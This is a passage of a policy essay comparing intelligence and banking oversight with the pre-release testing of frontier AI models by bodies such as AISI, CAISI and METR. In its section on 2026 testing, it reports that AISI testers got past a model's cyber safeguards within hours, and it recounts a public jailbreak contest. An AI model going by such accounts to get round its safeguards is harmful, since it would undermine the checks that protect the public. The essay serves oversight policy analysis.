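Having defenders chair the board is a stronger internal safeguard than giving them one vote among many, although the chair is still part of GCHQ. The commissioner's inspectors visited twice in 2019 and watched the board meet. They found that GCHQ was making careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far it was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. They recommended stronger oversight by ministers. GCHQ was due to send the foreign secretary its first annual report on the process.

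A count of disclosed flaws would not have revealed the combined risk from those kept secret. Each decision to keep a flaw secret can be reasonable even when the decisions together leave the country badly exposed. AI testers could make a similar mistake if they compare each model only with the one before it. A series of releases could pass, each slightly more dangerous than the last, without anyone deciding that the total increase is acceptable.

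At first, the commissioner reviewed the process only because GCHQ's director had asked, much as METR works at Anthropic by invitation. IPCO's *The Equities Process* records that regulations gave the review a statutory basis on 8 December 2022. A future director who dislikes the findings can no longer simply end the reviews. GCHQ and its reviewer had four years to learn how inspections worked before the government made them permanent, and AISI could use a similar trial period.

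The reviewer still depends on ministers for money and publication. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the equities work is one of several duties the office has taken on without extra funding since 2017, and its budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4%. In an unrelated matter in 2023, the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the decision and received them in September 2024, though an official with less standing than a senior judge might have given up.

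Parliament can learn of a particular case and still be unable to tell the public much. The Record quotes a passage from an Intelligence and Security Committee report about a GCHQ investigation in late 2022. The passage shows that GCHQ applied its equities process and thought it had to act on "an unacceptable cyber-security risk", but asterisks replace the cause, the effect and what GCHQ did.

### AI shortens the life of a secret flaw

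An agency that keeps a software flaw secret runs the risk that someone else will soon find it. That risk used to be fairly low. A 2017 RAND study, which Zero Day cites, found that one set of flaws available to the US government generally lasted seven years or more.

AI has made this problem worse. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic would give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw, because other models are increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model can find. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, will shorten its own deadline in stages for similar reasons. A yearly review of the flaws an agency has kept secret looks very slow by comparison. In *After the Flood*, written with the former White House official Jason Healey, Daniel (2026) argues that the American process must change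 because AI will soon discover many more flaws.

The Trump administration's GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse also needs to be clearly separated from the VEP. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the clearinghouse passes reports of flaws to software makers through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. But the Pentagon helps to manage it, and two parts of the Pentagon, the NSA and Cyber Command, sit on the VEP board that decides which flaws to exploit. A company that reports a flaw to get it fixed will want a rule that bars agencies from keeping the flaw secret for hacking, and the government could publish that rule without helping attackers.

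### Examiners inside the bank

Anthropic compared METR's access to that of bank supervisors, and the comparison is useful partly because it shows what METR lacks. At the largest American banks, teams of examiners work on a single bank full time, some of them from desks in its offices. By law, they can see its books and question its staff. They write up problems as "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" for urgent ones, and rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 on capital, management, access to cash and other areas. If the bank does not fix a problem, they can lower its rating, negotiate an informal agreement or issue a formal order.

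The formal orders are mostly public, but almost everything before them is "confidential supervisory information". This belongs to the regulator, so a bank may not publish even a flattering rating without permission. The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption specifically for bank examinations. Supervisors justify this secrecy mainly by arguing that bankers will be franker with an examiner who cannot repeat what they say, and that news of a bad rating could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and destroy a bank that might have recovered.

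Working inside a bank also carries a known risk that supervisors will start deferring to it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. The report became public only because a commission investigating the crisis obtained it. METR's right to publish gives it some protection against such deference, since outsiders can judge whether its criticism is getting softer.

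### Silicon Valley Bank and its 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and took their deposits, most of which were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

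The bank's supervisors knew it had problems. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they finished doing so. They also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required improvements, but never delivered it.

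Depositors and investors could not see any of this. The Federal Reserve published the total number of open findings across groups of banks, but no one could use those totals to identify problems at a particular bank. California's anonymised incident reports will have the same limitation.

Three bodies then investigated. The Federal Reserve published its review first, on 28 April, seven weeks after the failure. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers but also wrote that supervisors had not grasped how serious the weaknesses were, and had not made the bank fix the ones they did identify. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting. Barr traced this partly to looser rules and a less assertive approach under his predecessor. The review was unusually candid, and the Federal Reserve released examination documents with it that it would normally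 have kept secret. But Barr had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, so he was judging events for which he shared responsibility. Michelle Bowman, another governor, complained that the rest of the board had not reviewed the report before publication.

The law requires the Federal Reserve's inspector general to investigate when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, and this one cost an estimated $16.1 billion. The report, published in September 2023, found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth in size and complexity, and that examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising interest rates would affect its bonds. The inspector general, who unlike Barr had not run the supervision, reached much the same conclusion as he did.

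The GAO, Congress's auditor, looked at why warnings had not led to action. Its preliminary review in April 2023 found that supervisors had failed to escalate in time. In March 2024 it reported that the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked clear, measurable criteria for when an examiner should take stronger action than a warning.

Congress tried to solve that problem in 1991 by requiring regulators to step in when a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank met its capital requirements almost until it failed, partly because the rules let it exclude most of its bond losses from the calculation. The GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring triggers besides capital.

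The examiners, who were the internal control in this case, found many of the problems. The failure was in acting on those findings, and confidentiality kept anyone outside from noticing it in time. Legislation helped most after the collapse, by guaranteeing two investigations that the Federal Reserve did not control. A GAO audit of unresolved findings before March 2023 might have done more good. The law lets the GAO audit the supervision of banks that are still open, although it may not name them publicly.

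### Stress tests publish the result and hide the model

Regulators do publish one kind of judgement on named banks, the results of stress tests. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest American banks would lose in a severe recession and published the figures. Ten of the banks had to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. No run followed, and many economists think the results restored confidence by showing that the other banks were sound. The Federal Reserve has since made the tests annual.

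For most of that time it published only an outline of its models. It feared that banks would buy whatever assets the models treated too leniently, and that if they all did, one mistake in a model would hurt them all together. Banks objected more strongly once the results began to determine how much capital each had to hold, because they could not inspect the formula behind a legal requirement. Banking and business groups sued in December 2024.

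In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and to invite comments on the scenarios and on major model changes before using them. Barr, still a governor, opposed the plan. He warned that banks would be able to game the tests and that public consultation would make the models slow to change.

The same dispute is likely over AI tests, but an AI model can memorise published answers, whereas a bank has to change its business to exploit a published model. The Federal Reserve's proposal is therefore a better precedent for publishing scoring rules than for publishing test questions.

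Named results can also give false reassurance if the test covers the wrong danger. Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced its first stress test until 2024. Even if it had taken the 2022 test, the test would probably have missed the risk that destroyed the bank, because the main scenario assumed that interest rates would fall. A pass on the US government's benchmark, which covers only hacking, could similarly mislead people about a model's other dangers.

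### Which features would work for AI testing

The strongest argument for secrecy in banking, that a bad result could make customers withdraw their deposits, hardly applies to AI. A bad test result might lower an AI company's share price or send customers to a competitor, but investors and customers usually have a right to know about defects. The VEP's reason for secrecy applies while a dangerous weakness remains unfixed, but mostly stops applying once it is patched.

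Anonymous reporting is harder for AI than for banking because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The United States has thousands of banks, so a total for a group of them rarely identifies one. If CAISI reported that one unnamed developer had ignored a warning, journalists would probably work out which one, and officials might respond by removing so much detail that Congress learned nothing. It would be more practical to name the developer after a fixed delay, or once the model is on sale.

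Measurement is also much less mature in AI testing than in bank supervision. Bank supervisors can compare their ratings with decades of failures, and they still misjudged Silicon Valley Bank. AI testers have almost no such record. Software flaws are similarly hard to assess. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers find it hard to judge how much risk a flaw poses because they do not know everywhere their code has ended up. A legal trigger based on one capability score could therefore fail as the capital trigger did. Some triggers could instead be based on simpler facts that a legislator can understand without being able to judge the test, such as a warning that has gone unanswered for 30 days or a tester who did not get the final version of a model.

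Bank examiners can confidently ask for records because the law backs them and because a bank needs a charter and deposit insurance to operate. AISI has nothing comparable to withhold from an American developer, so placing staff in developers' offices, as examiners are placed in banks, without the examiners' powers would give it only part of what makes them effective.

The two regimes differ most in speed. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent longer drafting one agreement than some frontier models spend as the newest on the market, while the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) sets its deadlines in days. Agencies ignored the first VEP charter for three years, so written deadlines are not enough, but they do show that officials think agencies can decide this quickly. An AI testing body could set similar limits for telling a developer about a dangerous result, getting an answer and checking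 the fix, and an auditor could count how often it missed them.

The inspector general's automatic review would also be easy to apply to AI testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and its fellow investigators had six days at OpenAI because that was what OpenAI offered. Congress could require an inspector general to investigate whenever a model tested by a government institute causes serious harm, and to report within six months on what the institute knew and whom it told.

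## Whether legal compulsion makes the testing better or worse

An inspector general who investigated a bad release could only find out what the testers knew, and what they knew would depend on what the developer had given them. A legal duty to cooperate seems likely to get testers more from the developer, though defenders of voluntary testing think it might get them less.

Opponents of legal compulsion argue that developers share more with a tester they trust, and that a company facing penalties will have its lawyers write the answers. They also point out that rules go out of date quickly when models change every few months. A country with no major developers could also lose access if companies stopped sending models rather than comply.

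Supporters of compulsion reply that companies can already stop sending models to testers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Companies also decide how much testers see and for how long, and can ignore the findings.

### What testers received in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allow a partial check of these claims. Both include statements from outside testers. Developers write the cards, so if anything the cards probably make the testers' access look better than it was.

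| Tester and model | What the developer supplied | Time | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Two versions from before release, with content filters off | 2 to 9 April | Did not have the exact version released; did not test systematically for jailbreaks |
| CAISI, GPT-5.5 | A version close to the final one, and one that refuses less | Not published | None reported |
| AISI, GPT-5.5 | The same two kinds of version | Not published | Could not check the final safeguards |
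| AISI, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Early versions of Mythos 5; the final cyber safeguards of Fable 5 | "Compressed", by AISI's account | Had not finished testing the safeguards at release |
| METR, Mythos 5 | Remote access and a little company information | Not published | Wanted more time, tests and information |

For GPT-5.5, the government institutes received a version that refuses less, which would have been hard to get without goodwill. SecureBio tested with the filters switched off, but the model itself still refused so many requests in one biology test that SecureBio could conclude little from the results.

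Time was a bigger problem. AISI's testers took a few hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards and get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. They were still working on complete attacks when Anthropic released the model on 9 June. AISI wrote in 2024 that its most thorough tests can take several weeks.

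Those days of expert testing were valuable. Anthropic also ran a public contest to attack an older model with similar safeguards. About 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on a specific task. The results are not directly comparable, because the contest's tasks were harder than AISI's single questions and contestants could not automate their attacks as easily. AISI also warned against using its timings to rank safeguards. Still, a few specialists with good access found weaknesses quickly, and it's reasonable to think they would have found more with another fortnight.

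Testers received even less information about the models. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more from the developer. AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their models, according to a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

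A law could address the shortages of time and information, but not a shortage of money. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 on simulated network attacks, it capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The model was still improving when it reached the cap, so an attacker with a larger budget could probably have done better than the published result.

### What developers did with the results

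Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed them all before the release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that praises the British approach. A regulator probably couldn't have improved much on that. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that simulates attacks, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back.

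The 2026 cards are less reassuring. Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI was still extending its attack, and said it would keep working with AISI on the safeguards. Three days later the US government issued its export-control directive, after reports that other researchers had also got past those safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without AISI's confirmation that the final safeguards worked. It relied instead on other tests, in which the safeguards had blocked every serious jailbreak that outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but neither company needed anyone else's agreement.

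Developers also decide how to present the findings. Anthropic printed METR's doubts about Mythos 5 in full, but its summary at the front of the card says only that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion. A legislator who read only the summary would not learn that METR had wanted more time and information.

The rules don't require companies to change anything in response to findings. Companies fix many of the problems anyway, but they don't have to wait for someone to check the fixes before release.

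### Whether a legal duty would make companies less helpful

Trust has clearly helped. In June, METR was testing Mythos 5 remotely with little information from the company. By October, six of its staff had desks at Anthropic, though no law required this. But AISI, which is among the most respected testers in the world, has not received information about training in almost three years. Companies seem willing to let testers probe a model from outside, but much less willing to share how they built it. If testers need that information, waiting for more trust doesn't look like a promising way to get it.

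Legal compulsion could plausibly make companies' answers more guarded, but there is little direct evidence of this in AI testing. The EU's AI Office has been able to fine companies only since August. Companies are also guarded under voluntary arrangements, as when OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Bank examiners have legal powers but still depend on frank conversations, which they protect by keeping them confidential.

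The effect of legal compulsion on testing depends largely on what the law punishes. A company's staff have a reason to hide weaknesses if it risks a fine whenever a test goes badly, but a reason to disclose them if it risks a fine only for withholding results or supplying the wrong version.

Rules about particular tests would soon become outdated. When OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.5, the best result on AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network was three completions in ten attempts. By June, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had each completed it in six of ten. AISI had also built a harder network, on which models had already reached step 21 of 23. A statute that named the first network as its standard would have needed amending within months.

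A duty to supply the final model and its safeguards some weeks before release would last much longer, but it would still need careful drafting. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a law would have to specify whether testing covers only the underlying model or also an agent that has tools, passwords and internet access. The tests that went wrong at AISI in July suggest that it should cover agents too, since the agents in those tests could reach outside people and systems only because they had internet access.

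### What AISI and CAISI show about losing access

Narayan's main argument against switching to a legal duty was that AISI had won its access through ability. AISI has more resources than its American counterpart. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government backing, apparently spread over several years. Most of its staff can earn no more than £145,000, and many gave up much higher pay at AI companies to join.

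CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that staff have been leaving. The White House pushed out one director in April, the next resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

AISI's skill made companies want to work with it, but did not secure its access to new models. Although AISI was more capable than CAISI, it lost out in September because the White House wanted the US government, which had power over the companies, to test new models first. A month earlier, CEPA had quoted Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, describing AISI's partnership with the US government as "very robust".

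Under a British testing law, Anthropic would have had to choose between obeying the British government, obeying the US government and leaving the British market until the two governments agreed. Leaving might have helped British negotiators, because companies would have lost sales while they waited, but it might also have left British businesses without the best models for defending their systems.

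The EU has a bigger market to bargain with. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed its code of practice, so legal duties do not automatically drive companies away. A few weeks before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, Narayan remarked that no other country outside the United States seemed to have legal access before release. That may still be true, since it is disputed how far those powers apply before release.

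OpenAI's position has also shifted. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that the company now wants governments to impose mandatory safety requirements, including independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. TechRadar notes that rich companies can afford such rules more easily than their rivals. Even so, OpenAI would find it awkward to leave a country for requiring the independent assessment it has publicly asked for.

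A law also needs people to carry it out. In February the chair of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission told Parliament that money was the greatest obstacle to regulating AI. The commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which amounts to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. This suggests that a new regulator with a small budget would mostly react to harm. But the commission was talking about discrimination, where it already has legal powers, so this doesn't show that AISI can do without them.

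### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The Commons business committee wants AISI to supply evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the limits, but others would give both jobs to AISI. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making it an independent regulator that can set and enforce safety standards. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) also favours AISI as the regulator because of its technical expertise. The article cites Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models.

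Combining testing and regulation in one body would keep scarce experts together. Two bodies would compete for the same people, both offering public salaries that AI companies can easily beat. A regulator that could not interpret a test itself would have to rely on AISI or, worse, on the developer. Passing evidence between them also takes time, and a few days matter when a release is a month away. The EU has combined the roles in its AI Office.

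One argument for keeping testing separate from regulation is that an engineer may tell a tester that a safeguard is weak, but hesitate to tell someone who can fine the company for it. Another is that the tests are uncertain. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too new for its evaluations to certify a system as safe. If AISI were also the regulator, it would have to turn uncertain results into yes-or-no decisions and defend them in court, which would make it harder to admit later that a test had been wrong.

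Keeping AISI separate from the regulator helps companies speak frankly only if AISI can keep some of what they say confidential. If it had to pass everything on, companies would treat talking to AISI as talking to the regulator, but the regulator could not do its job if AISI told it nothing. A workable law might require AISI to report a few listed things within a day or two, such as a capability above the limit set by ministers or a developer's failure to supply the final version, and let ordinary technical discussions stay confidential. On balance, that seems better than merging the two bodies, but only if the regulator can afford enough experts to question AISI's conclusions.

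A testing body without enforcement powers can still be subject to political control. CAISI cannot fine anyone, yet the White House planned in October to move three of CAISI's senior officials under Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others hope the move will bring it more influence and money. A testing law would need to specify who can appoint and dismiss the head of the testing body, whether or not that body also enforces the rules.

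### A hypothetical finding on day 12

To compare the arrangements, suppose an American company submits a model for testing 30 days before its planned release. On day 12, with the safeguards off, testers watch the model take over a well-defended corporate network without human help. The company's own tests had missed this. The example leaves aside the duties that laws in California and Europe would add.

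Under AISI's 2024 plan, a finding like this would trigger its most thorough tests, which might not finish by day 30. Somebody would then have to decide whether to wait for the full results or release the model on interim ones.

**Company controls with embedded assessors.** An assessor with METR's access at Anthropic would probably hear about the finding quickly. At OpenAI, Apollo would be entitled to examine it only if it fell within the agreed models, dates and questions. Assessors can question staff and criticise a decision to release, but they cannot stop the release. Senior managers can, and so can the board if it is told about the finding. The public would probably read about the finding in the system card on day 30 and in the assessors' report later.

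**The White House framework.** Under the June order, trusted partners would receive the model on day 30 and could use the time before the public release to strengthen their defences. None of the other arrangements provides for this, and it could be very useful if the model has a hacking capability.

The NSA and other agencies would learn of the finding. The order gives them no power to delay the release, but officials could ask the company to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, or turn to export controls. Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know whether a bad result extends the review, how much the developer learns about the result, or how the developer could appeal.

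Under the British voluntary arrangement, AISI would warn the developer. It would also share what it had learned with the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, as Narayan described to the Business and Trade Committee in July. The developer would decide whether to delay the release. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised MPs that they would take such a warning seriously, but MPs could not hold them to that on day 12 because the MPs wouldn't know about the warning. AISI might publish its evaluation soon after release. It published its evaluation of Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic's announcement.

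The regulator proposed by the Commons committee would receive AISI's evidence and could require independent verification and delay or prohibit release in Britain. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee wants it to be clear what right of challenge exists. If the regulator delayed release in Britain but the company released the model elsewhere on day 30, attackers abroad could use it against British networks while British defenders waited for access.

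In the table, "unknown" marks points that depend on the secret framework, and "undecided" marks points that a British bill would have to settle.

| Arrangement | Who learns | Who may question the developer | Who can delay release | When the legislature hears | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company controls with embedded assessors | Company staff; assessors, if within their scope; the board, if told | Assessors and the board | Managers or the board | No set time; probably from the system card | System card, then the assessors' report with redactions |
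| White House framework | NSA and other agencies; how much the developer learns is unknown | Officials; any role for outside experts is unknown | The developer; officials by request or under other laws; any power to extend the review is unknown | The order requires no report; anything further is unknown | Nothing guaranteed; any duty to publish is unknown |
| British voluntary arrangement | AISI, the developer, security agencies and probably ministers | AISI and ministers; MPs, once they know to ask | The developer | When a minister chooses | System card; possibly an AISI evaluation |
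| Proposed British regulator | AISI, the developer and the regulator; ministers' role in single cases is undecided | The regulator and independent verifiers | The developer, or the regulator within Britain | Undecided | Undecided |

No arrangement guarantees that legislators hear about the finding before day 30. A statute could easily add such a guarantee, for example by requiring the regulator to tell a committee chair in confidence within three days. The FRONTIER Act has a three-day rule for notifying Congress, but it applies only after the government has issued an emergency order, so Congress would hear nothing if the developer quietly agreed to fix the problem.

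Now suppose the developer does fix it and sends testers a new version on day 25, leaving them five days to check the repair. But their copy has a configuration error, as happened with GPT-5.5. Under the voluntary arrangements, the company can release the model anyway and mention the problem in its system card. The proposed regulator could make the company send a working copy and wait for the result.
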